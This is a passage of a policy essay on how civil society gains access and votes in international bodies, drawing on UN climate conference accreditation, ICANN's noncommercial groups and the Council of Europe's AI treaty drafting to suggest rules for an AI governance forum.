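The coordinator also argued in the letter that Northern organisations use their badges to bring young people and colleagues from developing countries. Citizens' Climate International did pass some of its badges to campaigners from the South. But the Northern group then decides which Southern campaigners attend. The head of the Caribbean group said the group used to rely on "the generosity of other organisations" for extra passes, and was glad it no longer had to.

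A third argument was that NGOs without badges would ask governments for them, which would let governments control who attends. Some NGOs may have done so, but the totals don't show a shift. Attendance on governments' guest badges fell from 23,774 at COP28 to 12,784 at COP29 and 8,979 at COP30, a steeper fall than for observers.

It is harder to tell whether the new algorithm worked as intended. The share of attending organisations with Western headquarters fell from 66% at COP28 to 63% at COP29 and 61% at COP30, the lowest in ten conferences. But this measure misses most of the effect, because a group cut from twelve badges to two still counts as one organisation.

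Counting people shows a bigger change. At COP30, 37% of observers were Western nationals and 43% were Latin American or Caribbean. But the conference was in Brazil, and the secretariat had given priority to applications from that region. Africans made up only 7%, compared with 17% of registered observers at COP28 according to the secretariat's options paper. The paper may have measured this share differently, but there is no sign that African groups gained. The location of the conference seems to matter more than the algorithm, so Africa's share will probably rise in 2027, when Ethiopia hosts.

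### Equal shares, past attendance, regions and lotteries

An equal quota is the easiest rule to explain and leaves little to lobby for. At COP30 it would have given each group about four places. But networks can get more places by registering each affiliate separately. The secretariat has suggested treating affiliates as one organisation even if they are separately incorporated, though a Kenyan union would then share places with affiliated unions abroad.

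Allocating places by past attendance wastes fewer of them, since a group that sent ten people last year will probably send ten again. But it preserves existing imbalances. If every quota is proportional to last year's attendance, a group that starts with one place will never catch up with one that starts with ten. A group that misses a year because of visa problems also gets fewer places the next year. In the 2022 review of observer participation, observers proposed banning caps based on past attendance. They also wanted to protect groups that had brought five or fewer people to each of the last three conferences, according to UNFCCC's *Outcomes Summary Agenda Item 3. Admission and Registration*.

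Regional weighting addresses the dominance of rich countries, but an organisation's headquarters is a poor guide to whom it speaks for. A network of African campaigners with its headquarters in Geneva counts as Western. In an AI forum, an outsourcing association and a data labellers' union, both from Nairobi, would get the same regional bonus even though they disagree about most of the agenda.

The secretariat's options paper doesn't mention lotteries, which become more attractive as groups start to outnumber places. Suppose that 2,500 groups apply for the 2,000 places in Bonn. An equal quota would give each group four-fifths of a place. In a lottery, each group would have an 80% chance of a place and less than a 1% chance of missing out three years in a row. If groups that missed out had priority the following year, none would miss out two years in a row.

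A lottery can still exclude a whole interest by bad luck. If only two labellers' unions applied, there would be about a 4% chance that both lost. Holding a separate draw within each constituency would guarantee each at least one place. Organisers would also have to hold the draw months ahead, because people need time to get visas.

Most participants in the review's discussions favoured deleting inactive organisations from the list, but this would not free many places, because groups that don't apply for places don't use any. Most also liked having different badges for different purposes, so that somebody who only wants to speak at a side event doesn't use up a full badge. The main worries were that most people would still ask for full access, and that the badges would create a class system.

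### Badges from governments

People who can't get a badge through an NGO can ask a government for one. More people attended COP28 on the "Party overflow" badges that governments give their guests than through all the observer organisations together. At COP30, 135 governments used these badges, and Brazil, as host, had another 1,324 guests. Overflow badges can help an unregistered movement, but governments choose the guests and are unlikely to choose their fiercest critics.

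At COP29, Malaysia gave 151 overflow badges to people from companies and eight to people from civil society, according to an analysis by the campaign group RimbaWatch reported in Eco-Business' *Malaysia's future COP delegation needs more representation from climate-affected communities, not corporations*. Some of the companies were expanding their use of fossil fuels. No indigenous community got a badge, nor did any civil society group from Sabah or Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo.

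Malaysia's environment ministry replied that it always offers badges to civil society, that the organisers limited the size of delegations, and that the companies were helping to find solutions. Helping to find solutions is a fair reason to bring some companies, but a limit on delegation size can't explain why companies got 19 times as many badges as civil society. Malaysian NGOs could also attend through their own accreditation, so there may have been more than eight Malaysian campaigners in Baku.

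Rich countries use overflow badges in a similar way. A Transparency International analysis, reported in *COP31* (Gulati, 2026), found that EU governments registered 780 business delegates for COP31 in November 2026, 98% of them on overflow badges. It also found that 19% of all national delegates declined to state their relationship with whoever had nominated them. Publicity may have some effect, though. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports that EU governments invited fewer fossil fuel lobbyists than before, although France and Belgium still brought some.

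The secretariat does not control whom governments bring. Draft conclusions from the Bonn talks in June 2026 only referred governments back to an earlier invitation to consider how overflow badges affect observers. A cap on these badges would do more, but the governments that hand them out would have to agree to it.

### Counting the fossil fuel industry

The best-known figures on industry attendance come from the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition, which counted 636 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP27, 2,456 at COP28, 1,773 at COP29 and more than 1,600 at COP30. The coalition says it reads the provisional list of participants line by line.

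The 12% rise that campaigners announced at COP30 was in fossil fuel lobbyists' share of everyone attending, which reached about one in 25. Their share rose because the conference was smaller. The number of lobbyists fell, as the Irish Examiner's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says* makes clear.

The apparent fourfold increase at COP28 is also misleading. COP28 was much larger than the previous conference and was the first to require participants to disclose whom they represented. Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29* acknowledges that the new rule revealed many lobbyists who would probably have gone unnoticed before. The earlier count of 636 is therefore probably too low.

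Provisional lists also include people who never turn up. For COP30, UNFCCC (2025) listed 11,990 people on overflow badges, a third more than attended. Comparisons with vulnerable countries are even weaker. The Independent reported that lobbyists outnumbered the Philippine delegation by nearly 50 to one, but almost any large group at the conference would have outnumbered it too.

A defender of the industry could also object that a list of employers doesn't show what each person came to do. An oil company's expert on carbon storage is counted the same way as a colleague who came to weaken the text. The coalition partly addressed this objection in its COP31 analysis by selecting companies and associations for their record of lobbying against climate policy. But Kick Big Polluters Out also included technology and food companies this time, and its headline figure of 103 is a count of organisations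 rather than people, so it isn't comparable with figures from earlier years.

Despite these problems, the counts are good evidence that well over a thousand people with fossil fuel ties registered for each of the three conferences from 2023 to 2025. An AI forum could produce better figures by recording each participant's employer and publishing a final list of attendees.

### Visas

Accreditation doesn't help delegates who can't enter the host country. In 2025, more than 220 delegates from Africa and Asia had trouble getting visas for the Bonn talks. Gilliver reports that Germany refused only 25 of them, while 167 applications were still unprocessed. As a result, Burundi, Cameroon, Egypt, Morocco and Rwanda had no representatives. A late decision keeps delegates out just as a refusal does, but officials don't have to justify a delay.

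The complaints continued in June 2026. Randa Khaled, of the Egyptian environmental group Greenish, had accreditation, applied for a visa on time and paid €150, but was still waiting when the talks began. That is more than a month's pay for a data labeller who earns five dollars a day. Germany refused a visa to a Ghana-based employee of the think tank Power Shift Africa.

Host countries can fix much of this. Azerbaijan gave registered participants free electronic visas for COP29, and observers told the secretariat that a similar system had helped at COP28. Bonn is a harder case, because the talks return every year to the secretariat's home city and Germany is slow to issue visas. In June 2026 governments again urged "the relevant authorities" to simplify the process.

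Groups that want to attend UN meetings in New York depend on the United States to let them in. Its 1947 agreement with the UN forbids it to impede the travel of representatives of NGOs with consultative status. A group admitted only to one conference may have less protection. Even governments cannot rely on getting in. Before the General Assembly session of September 2025, the United States denied visas to Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead.

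### Money and language

The convention's trust fund paid for 349 people to attend COP29, all government delegates or officers of the negotiations. Observers have no equivalent fund, and Franciscans International's *COP30 Recommendations for the host country* (2025) lists a lack of financial support among the main barriers they face. The hosts of COP28, however, funded two representatives from each constituency and 100 young people.

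The secretariat has proposed a permanent fund for observers from developing countries, partly financed by annual fees on organisations from developed ones. The fees would depend on revenue, so a small charity in Berlin would pay less than a large foundation. But a wealthy industry association in the Gulf might pay nothing, because its country might not count as developed. Charging every organisation above a certain income would be fairer.

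Language is a less obvious barrier. Even many local campaigners at the conference in Brazil had to work in a foreign language, because Portuguese is not an official UN language. Side events may have no interpretation, and the secretariat has asked hosts to provide more of it at affordable rates. Funding for a labeller who can answer questions only in Swahili has to cover an interpreter as well as a ticket.

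### Taking part from home

Remote access avoids visas and airfares, but few people use it. For COP29, 4,865 people registered to take part online, and at least half never logged in. At COP30, 2,078 people from NGOs logged in at least once, while 9,433 attended in person. Much of the value of attending comes from meeting delegates informally, which is difficult on a video platform. Data labellers in Nairobi might still find remote access more useful than most people do, since they already work online and are only an hour or two ahead of Geneva. It would work better for giving evidence at a hearing than for taking part in a negotiation.

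Taking part from home doesn't protect people who fear punishment for what they say. The June 2026 draft conclusions from Bonn call for participants to be able to exercise their human rights "without fear of intimidation and repercussions". But UNFCCC also records that participants should respect the host country's laws, and that call offers little protection if those laws forbid the criticism a participant came to make. Governments asked the secretariat to publish its agreements with host countries as soon as possible after they enter into force, which would let groups check their protections before they book a flight.

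Publishing attendees' names can also make attendance more dangerous. The secretariat names everyone registered except support staff, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?*. Campaigners use the list to find oil executives, but a hostile government can use it to find its critics. An AI forum could let people at risk ask staff to withhold their names but still publish their organisation's. The exception should not cover anyone from a company or on a government's guest badge.

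An AI forum could give every admitted group one place, as long as there are enough, and share out the rest by a lottery within each constituency six months before the meeting. It could also pay for people to attend. At about $3,000 a trip, bringing two people from each of eight constituencies would cost $48,000. The organisers should reserve this money for people who could not otherwise come, and let the constituencies choose them. If the host government chose them, travel grants would work much like overflow badges.

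## Giving civil society seats and votes

Badges and travel money get people into a meeting, but at ICANN, the internet naming body, noncommercial groups also vote on policy. Votes give more influence than speaking slots, and other interests were already trying to get these votes at the meeting that founded the noncommercial group.

### Who counted as noncommercial

ICANN started in 1998 as a private nonprofit corporation in California. The people who designed its policy body came mostly from business. They created constituencies for trademark owners, other companies, internet providers, the registries that run domains, the registrars that sell them, and the operators of national domains such as .de. Mueller recalls in *Brief History of NCUC* that they added a noncommercial constituency only after somebody, reputedly a European Commission official, suggested it.

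This became the Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC), which first met in a Berlin hotel in May 1999. Two camps wanted to lead it. Milton Mueller, a Syracuse University professor who chaired the meeting, belonged to a camp of free speech advocates backed by a computer scientists' association. The other camp was the Internet Society, a nonprofit that got most of its money from companies and had proposed a trademark lawyer as the constituency's representative.

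An association of registrars also demanded to join, arguing that it was legally a nonprofit. Mueller asked whether civil liberties groups could join the registrars' constituency in return. The registrars said no, so he turned them away. He also turned away operators of Asian national domains.

Mueller's account comes from the winning side, and the losers complained to ICANN's board about an "exclusionary" attitude. A nonprofit that ran a small country's domain might well have had something in common with the NGOs. But Mueller's question is still a good test. An AI forum could use it to stop a trade association that already votes with AI developers from voting again as a nonprofit. NCSG, the wider noncommercial group that NCUC now belongs to, excludes organisations that are represented elsewhere in ICANN.

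### The election of 2000 and what replaced it

ICANN originally planned to let internet users choose nine of its 19 directors. In October 2000 it held an online election for five of them, one from each region of the world. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email and postal address could register. About 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 activated their membership with a code ICANN mailed them, and 34,035 voted.

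Asia and the Pacific cast 17,745 of those votes and Africa cast 130. Each region elected one director, so a vote from Africa counted about 136 times as much as one from Asia and the Pacific. A majority of 66 voters could have chosen Africa's director.

Two of the winners were outspoken critics of ICANN: Karl Auerbach, an American network engineer, and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Auerbach had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and won in 2002.

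By then the board was abandoning elections. In 2001, a committee led by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, had suggested that ICANN keep them but let only domain holders vote. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued in February 2002 that electing directors from a self-selected pool of unknown voters was fatally flawed, and new bylaws abolished the elected seats later that year. Lynn's objection had merit, since a medium-sized company could have outvoted all of Africa. Critics suspected that the board objected more to who had won than to how they were elected. That suspicion is hard to dismiss, because Bildt's proposal would have addressed some of the problems.

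The people who had registered could do little about it. Before the vote, ICANN (2000) had adopted bylaws under which it had no members as defined by California's nonprofit law, which gives members legal rights against a board. To make its elections last, a forum should put them in a rule that its board cannot change alone.

In place of the election, ICANN created the At-Large Advisory Committee. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* give the committee 15 members. Five regional organisations of user groups choose two each, and ICANN's nominating committee chooses the other five. The committee advises the board, which must explain what it did with the advice. Governments' advice carries more weight, because the board needs a 60% vote to reject advice on which they all agree.

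At-Large now picks one of 16 voting directors, or 6% of the board, compared with the 47% that ICANN first planned for users. Until 2010 it had only a nonvoting liaison. It also sends five voters to the nominating committee, which chooses eight more directors. Since 2016 it has been one of five bodies, together called the Empowered Community, that can jointly overrule the board on some matters. The Empowered Community (2025) lists At-Large among the bodies that approved changes to the bylaws in January 2025. Organised users have therefore gained some power since 2002. But to influence the choice of a director, an ordinary user has to join a local group, which helps run a regional organisation, which helps fill the committee. This system is much harder to capture than an online vote, but it is also much harder for users to find out about.

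### Six seats instead of three

The council that makes policy for generic domains such as .com also gave commercial users more seats. A 2006 London School of Economics review found that NCUC, the noncommercial group, had 44 voting members, more than the trademark owners (33), other businesses (39) or internet providers (42). Each of the four groups had three seats, so the three commercial groups together had nine.

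According to ICANN, a board committee proposed equal numbers in 2008 and said this reflected "only a sense of equity". The new council took its seats in October 2009.

| Group | Votes before | Votes after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noncommercial | 3 | 6 |
| Commercial users | 9 | 6 |
| Registries and registrars | 12 (six people with two votes each) | 6 |
| Nominating committee's appointees | 3 | 2, plus one without a vote |
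| Total | 27 | 20 |

The reform doubled the noncommercial groups' seats and raised their share of the votes from 11% to 30%. However, it also split the council into two houses, and an ordinary motion now needs a majority in both. Under the old rules, the noncommercial groups' best winning coalition was with the registries and registrars. Together they had 15 of the 27 votes, enough to outvote all the commercial users. Today the same coalition would win six of the seven votes in the registries' and registrars' house but only six of the 13 in the other, so its motion would fail.

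In return, noncommercial groups gained much more power to block decisions. The next table applies the voting thresholds in the bylaws, assuming that every councillor votes, each group votes together, and everyone outside the alliance votes the other way. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the house of 13 and the second for the house of seven.

| Action | Votes needed | Noncommercial alone | With their house's appointee | With registrars or registries | With commercial users |
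| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request a report on an issue | 4 and 2, or a majority of one house | Neither | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Start making policy within the council's remit | 5 and 3, or over two-thirds of one house | Neither | Neither | Can pass | Can pass |
| Pass an ordinary motion | 7 and 4 | Neither | Can block | Neither | Can block |
| Approve a new policy | 7 and 4, with support from three of the four groups | Neither | Can block | Can block | Can block |
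| Choose their house's director on ICANN's board | 8 of 13 | Can block | Can block | Can block | Can pass |

The noncommercial group can't pass anything alone. With one ally it can put an issue on the agenda or block a new policy, but it can't get a policy approved. A policy that the commercial users oppose needs all six noncommercial votes, the vote of the appointee in their house and at least four of the seven votes in the other house. Under the council's faster procedure, which requires a supermajority, it would need six of those seven.

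The appointee holds only one of 13 seats but decides the house's vote when two blocs of six disagree, because whichever side the appointee joins has a seven-vote majority in the house. On ordinary motions, one appointee therefore has as much power as six elected noncommercial councillors. *Civil society involvement in ICANN* (Gross, 2011) reports that in 2011 business users had two voters on the committee that picks the appointee, while noncommercial users had one. An AI forum that gives civil society and companies equal seats should consider carefully who picks the neutral member.

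### Joint elections or reserved seats

Once noncommercial groups had six seats, they had to decide how to fill them. In March 2009, Gross, Wong and colleagues submitted NCUC's draft charter to the board in their *Noncommercial Stakeholders Group Petition Form*. The charter would let all noncommercial members elect the councillors together. Members could form constituencies, but these would not have their own seats.

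Cheryl Preston, a law professor at Brigham Young University, wanted the opposite. She belonged to NCUC but was also trying to found a "CyberSafety" constituency, with support from CP80, a campaign to filter pornography out of ordinary web traffic. *Follow-Up to NCSG Charter-Structure Questions* (Preston, 2009) describes a plan to divide the six seats evenly among constituencies. If the seats didn't divide evenly, each constituency would get one and the constituencies' delegates would allocate the rest.

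In the same email exchange, Mueller asked what would happen if an old constituency had 50 members and a new one had ten. The table shows the result under each draft and under a proportional election, which neither side proposed. It gives every member one equal vote and assumes that each constituency supports its own candidates.

| Rule | Seats for the 50 | Seats for the ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even division among constituencies | 3 | 3 |
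| Joint election, three seats a year | 6 | 0 |
| Proportional election of all six at once | 5 | 1 |

Dividing the seats evenly gives a member of the small constituency five times as much power as a member of the large one. It also rewards anyone who can start another constituency. ICANN's staff told Mueller that four constituencies might split six seats 2-2-1-1 or 3-1-1-1, and that every constituency the board approved should get at least one seat.

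But the joint election shuts out the minority. Each member must split its votes equally among as many candidates as there are seats, so a united majority of 51% wins every seat every year. Preston told Ermert (2009), in *Special Interests Seeking Power In ICANN's New Stakeholder Group*, that this would leave newcomers and minority views without enough representation. That complaint is justified under this voting rule, whatever the merits of filtering pornography. Mueller replied, also rightly, that a "small minority view" should not get a guaranteed seat by calling itself a constituency. A proportional vote would meet both objections if all six seats were filled at once. If only three were filled at a time, the ten members in this example would again win no seat.

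Under NCUC's draft, a minority could still get a working group created. If a fifth of the members supported one, all six councillors had to vote for it, even if they disliked the idea. The minority could then argue its case in the group, which was open to people without council seats. Because constituencies held no seats, the draft could let as few as three organisations or ten individuals form one, whereas a forum that gives each constituency a vote needs stricter rules.

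ICANN's staff preferred constituencies. IP Justice's *Everyone is a Noncommercial User of the Internet* reports that 63 organisations and 55 individuals supported NCUC's draft in the public comments, and that only the people who wrote Preston's draft supported it. IP Justice is hardly neutral, since its director, Robin Gross, chaired NCUC. But Robert Hoggarth, ICANN's senior policy director, had already told Ermert that the number of supporters was unlikely to decide the matter. ICANN's *GNSO Improvements* (2009) records that the board ordered changes to the submitted charters in May 2009. In June, staff produced their own version. On 30 July the board approved a temporary noncommercial charter by ten votes to three, according to ICANN (2009).

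The board also decided to appoint three of the six noncommercial councillors itself for the first term. NCUC's *Call to the ICANN Board to Correct Problems with the NCSG Charter* (2009) quotes ICANN's explanation that noncommercial participation was "not yet sufficiently diverse or robust". NCUC replied that it had 142 members in 48 countries, while 58% of the business constituency's members came from the United States.

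NCUC was right about diversity, but its letter is weaker evidence of support than it looks. Almost half of the 142 members were individuals, who could not join before 2008. The names under the letter seem to be a list of members rather than of people who agreed with it, since they include the CP80 Foundation, which can hardly have wanted the board to reconsider NCUC's charter.

NCUC eventually won the main point, because the permanent charter has all members elect the councillors jointly. Of the members who voted, 70% supported the charter, and the board approved it in June 2011. But the charter does not oblige councillors to support a working group that a fifth of the members want, so minorities lost the protection NCUC had offered them.

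The charter also weights votes by size. An individual has one vote per seat, a small organisation has two and a large one has four. "Large" means more than 50 employees or more than 500 individual members. If an AI forum copied this rule, a think tank with 60 staff would have twice as many votes as a union of 400 data labellers.

### What the appointed councillors did

Rafik Dammak, one of the three councillors the board appointed, worked closely with other noncommercial members. The other two were a trademark lawyer at the American Red Cross and a representative of an Australian business users' group. Gross accuses both of siding with commercial interests and says trademark owners helped choose them.

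In June 2011 their house had to pick a director for ICANN's board. The noncommercial candidate was Avri Doria, who chaired NCSG's executive committee, but both councillors voted for the commercial candidate, who won. Gross writes that a Doria victory would have been close to a "mathematical certainty" if all six noncommercial councillors had voted for her.

Gross exaggerates what noncommercial groups lost. A director now needs eight of 13 votes. If the same threshold applied in 2011, either side would have had only seven votes with all six of its councillors and the appointee, and the house would have been deadlocked. With the two defectors, however, the commercial candidate could have reached exactly eight, so the appointments could still have decided the election. Doria joined the board in 2017 by another route, chosen by the nominating committee.

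The Red Cross shows how hard it is to define a noncommercial interest. Fraudsters imitate its name to collect donations after disasters, so it has good charitable reasons to want strong trademark rules. It helped found a second noncommercial constituency, for nonprofits' operational concerns, which the board approved in 2011. Gross called the new constituency a "Trojan horse" for big brands and predicted that trademark interests might capture NCSG within a couple of years. Gross also reports that a trademark lawyer applied to be the voting representative of several nonprofit clients at once.

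Joint elections are vulnerable to this kind of capture, especially when votes are weighted. One lawyer voting for ten large clients would have as many votes as 40 individuals. A forum could prevent this by letting each person vote on behalf of only one organisation. But the capture Gross feared does not seem to have happened, since noncommercial councillors went on opposing trademark owners over the privacy of people who register domains.

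### Who may see a domain owner's address

For most of ICANN's history, anyone could use a public directory called Whois to look up the name, postal address, email address and phone number of the person who had registered a domain. Trademark owners and the police used it to find fraudsters, but noncommercial groups objected that stalkers and hostile governments could also use it to find bloggers.

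In 2006 the old voting rules allowed noncommercial councillors to join the registries and registrars in adopting a narrow definition of the directory's purpose, against the commercial constituencies. The coalition achieved little, since in October 2007 the council rejected a plan to hide some of the data, and the directory stayed open for another decade.

Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, exposed registrars to fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. ICANN's board responded with emergency rules that let registrars hide domain owners' personal details. Legislators appear to have done what noncommercial votes had failed to do.

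The permanent policy would have failed without the votes of noncommercial groups. When the council approved its first part in March 2019, the business and trademark constituencies voted against it. They hold four of the 13 votes in their house, and the policy needed at least seven of the other nine, six of which belonged to noncommercial groups. The policy took effect in August 2025. Registrars wanted much the same result, to protect themselves from fines, and would probably have hidden European customers' data whatever the council did. The noncommercial groups had more influence on the details, such as who may ask to see hidden data and what reasons they must give.

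### The human rights clause

In 2016 the United States gave up its contract with ICANN, and ICANN rewrote its bylaws to make itself more accountable. The new bylaws commit it to respecting internationally recognised human rights "as required by applicable law". Noncommercial participants and human rights groups such as Article 19 pushed for this commitment in the working group that drafted the changes, and the board at first had doubts about it.

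The clause is good evidence that full participation helps. UN observers, by contrast, seldom get to draft the constitution of the body they observe. But the noncommercial group could not have forced the clause through with six votes, because the working group decided by consensus and other parts of ICANN also had to agree.

Opponents of the human rights clause also won large concessions. The clause creates no duties beyond existing law, does not require ICANN to enforce human rights against anyone else, and had no effect until the board adopted an interpretation of it in November 2019. It is hard to name an important decision that the clause has changed, though staff and working groups may consider human rights earlier than they used to.

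### The sale of .org

The Internet Society took over .org, the domain that many charities use, in 2003. According to Mueller's history, NCUC had backed its bid in return for a commitment to fund noncommercial participation at ICANN. In November 2019 the Internet Society announced it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities feared higher prices and censorship, and hundreds signed a petition against the sale.

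ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April 2020. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would take on.

This was probably civil society's biggest victory at ICANN, and the noncommercial seats had no formal part in it. The sale needed the board's consent under a contract, and the council votes on policy, not on contracts. Most of the charities that protested had never taken part in ICANN. Two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale. The board had a strong reason to listen, because the attorney general might take legal action against it.

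People who knew ICANN well may have explained the contract to everybody else and told them whom to lobby, but an observer could have done that without a seat. The year before, thousands of people, including noncommercial groups, had written to object to ICANN's plan to remove the limits on .org prices. The groups had the same seats and made much the same arguments, but the attorney general was not involved, and ICANN removed the limits.

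An AI forum could easily repeat this mistake if civil society votes on principles while staff negotiate the contracts with AI companies, because the contracts may contain all the important decisions.

### Capture and tired volunteers

Companies can also get around the council, even after a unanimous vote. In 2009 the board asked a special team to propose trademark protections for new domains. Ermert counted 11 intellectual property lawyers on it and one law professor for civil society. After an outcry the board set up a more balanced group, and the council approved its compromise unanimously. Trademark owners then lobbied governments and the board, and by June 2011 they had obtained further protections, according to Gross, who was on the losing side of the argument.

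Following an issue through all these bodies takes years, and commercial councillors can often do it as part of their jobs. The 2006 review estimated that NCUC could raise at most $2,850 a year from its members, compared with $38,000 for the business constituency. ICANN may pay for councillors' travel but doesn't have to. Councillors can serve two consecutive two-year terms and must then normally take a break, so filling six seats takes at least three new people every two years. Term limits stop a few veterans from holding the seats permanently, but a small group can run out of volunteers.

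ICANN has long known about this. In 2015, an outside review of the council by the consultancy Westlake Governance recommended funded programmes to recruit volunteers and more effort to reach people who don't speak English. From 2018 the council changed how its working groups operate, partly because volunteers were burning out. It now often gives each interest a fixed number of places in a group, so companies can't outnumber volunteers by sending more lawyers. However, the volunteers who fill those places still have to attend regularly, and the team on domain owners' data met by phone about twice a week for months.

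The bylaws also require regular reviews of ICANN's own accountability, and these have fallen behind. In February 2026, ICANN proposed a transitional article in response to complaints that it was breaking its own rules on these reviews (ICANN, 2026). The board approved the change on 3 May, and the Empowered Community then had a chance to reject it (ICANN notice, 2026). Holding fewer reviews would ease the load on the overworked volunteers, who are largely the same people who carry them out, but it would also give ICANN less evidence about whether those volunteers are being outnumbered or worn down.

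A forum that gives civil society votes should therefore pay the people who cast them. Six civil society councillors who each worked one day a week, at $300 a day for 48 weeks, would cost an AI forum $86,400 a year. A data labeller could then afford to serve, and an organisation with a large policy staff would have less of an advantage. The money should come from the forum's general budget under a fixed rule, because councillors who depend on the forum's staff or on a company for their pay may hesitate to vote against them.

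## Deciding which rooms admission opens

ICANN's noncommercial groups could at least vote on the policies that reached the council. Groups admitted to AI negotiations generally have no vote, so their influence depends heavily on whether they can attend the meetings where the text is drafted. Attendance matters little for this purpose at the UN's Global Dialogue, which negotiates no text. But a European treaty, an EU code of practice and a set of technical standards all contain rules for AI, and in each case some admitted groups could not attend important drafting meetings.

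### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019. Nongovernmental groups joined the working groups of the committee conducting the study. In 2022, a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to negotiate the treaty.

Observer status on the new committee seems to have been easy to get. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that the criminal justice group Fair Trials and the children's rights group 5Rights presented their cases to the heads of member states' delegations in September 2022 and got observer status at the same meeting. Four more groups got it in January 2023. Companies could also enter through a Council of Europe partnership with digital businesses. According to Council of Europe (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, 68 civil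 society and industry representatives took part as observers. They could speak in plenary meetings and propose wording, but only the 46 member states could vote.

The September 2022 meeting also set up a drafting group and limited it to potential parties to the treaty (states and the EU). The United States proposed this, and Canada and the UK supported it, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) note *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ICC says the committee never formally approved the proposal and that the minutes wrongly presented it as approved. The meeting's official list of decisions does include it (Council of Europe, 2022).

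The American motive was to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Officials gave similar reasons to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on seven interviews. They said a smaller group would work faster and that leaks had been complicating the talks.

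In January 2023, six observers asked the committee to let them join the drafting group, or at least watch in silence. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation. But the ICC reports that the UK and the EU suggested keeping the group closed, and that every other country then agreed. This settled any doubt about the September decision. Hoxtell found that the European Commission had at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the UK and the US.

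The committee's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, offered a compromise in which the plenary would meet before and after every drafting session. Observers would receive the new text within days, with reasons for the changes, and could comment on it. But Hoxtell reports that observers had little time to comment in practice. The drafting group's documents were also classified, which made it hard for associations to consult their members.

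### What the closed drafting group changed

The table compares the main civil society demands with the treaty that governments adopted in May 2024.

| Demand | Final text | Governments' positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same duties for companies as for public bodies | Full duties for public bodies and their contractors; each state chooses how to address risks from other companies | US, UK, Canada and Japan against; EU in favour |
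| No blanket exemption for national security | States need not apply the treaty to it, but other international law still binds them | EU against; US in favour of covering it |
| Explicit bans on unacceptable uses | No list of banned uses; each state considers whether it needs bans | Most preferred flexibility |
| Duties that start with early research | Research exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights | Most against |
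| Impact assessments | Required | Part of the first draft |

The closed group may not explain the first two defeats. In a 2023 letter, EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, civil society observers deeply regretted their exclusion. An open letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs* then called for equal coverage of companies and no blanket security exemption, but governments granted neither.

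But the American position on companies had little to do with who was in the room. The Biden administration had limited legal power to regulate private AI, Congress had not decided what it wanted, and US officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector. At the September 2022 plenary, with observers present, some delegations had already suggested focusing on the public sector. According to the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly (PACE), one of its committees also regretted the unequal treatment of companies, and governments didn't change the text for it either.

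The dispute over national security fits even less well with the theory that governments closed the drafting group to defeat civil society. The United States, which asked for the closed group, wanted the treaty to cover security uses, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this. Civil society therefore had a powerful ally inside the group on this question, but the ally failed to get its position adopted.

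The obstacle was the EU's mandate, which observers could not easily have changed even with a better argument in Strasbourg. ECNL (2023), a European centre for nonprofit law, published a detailed case against the exemption, noting that countries outside the Council of Europe were likely to join the treaty, so negotiators could not rely on the European Convention on Human Rights to fill the gap. Observers could make this point in plenary and in writing.

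Of the treaty's losses, the missing list of bans is the one that exclusion is most likely to have helped cause. The first draft, which observers discussed in September 2022, defined some practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The final treaty names none. If observers had been in the drafting group, they might have saved a narrow ban by proposing exceptions as objections came up. But governments also wanted a flexible treaty that many countries would sign, which is enough to explain the change, so the order of events alone can't show whether exclusion contributed.

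Civil society did win some changes from outside. Hoxtell credits it with the duty to assess AI's impact on human rights, though the first draft already had a chapter on this. The evidence is stronger for two other changes. One is a reminder that security activities must comply with international law, as they already had to. The other is the passages on environmental impact in the official commentary. Observers had their clearest influence on this commentary, which binds governments least and states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

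Companies were also outside the drafting group, but this hardly hurt them. Hoxtell found that they said little because they realised early that the treaty would not create new direct duties for them. Exclusion harms a group much less when governments inside already share its aims.

The concession on companies was meant to bring in the United States, which signed the treaty in September 2024 but has not ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, and by October 2026 the EU was the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and Norway have declared they will apply its principles to private companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

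Once the treaty is in force, its members will have 12 months to agree on rules of procedure for their meetings, and those rules could give observers better access. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) sets out what the EU wants from the rules, chiefly 27 votes for itself. It doesn't mention observers, and it bars the Commission from discussing national security at the meetings.

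### The EU code of practice

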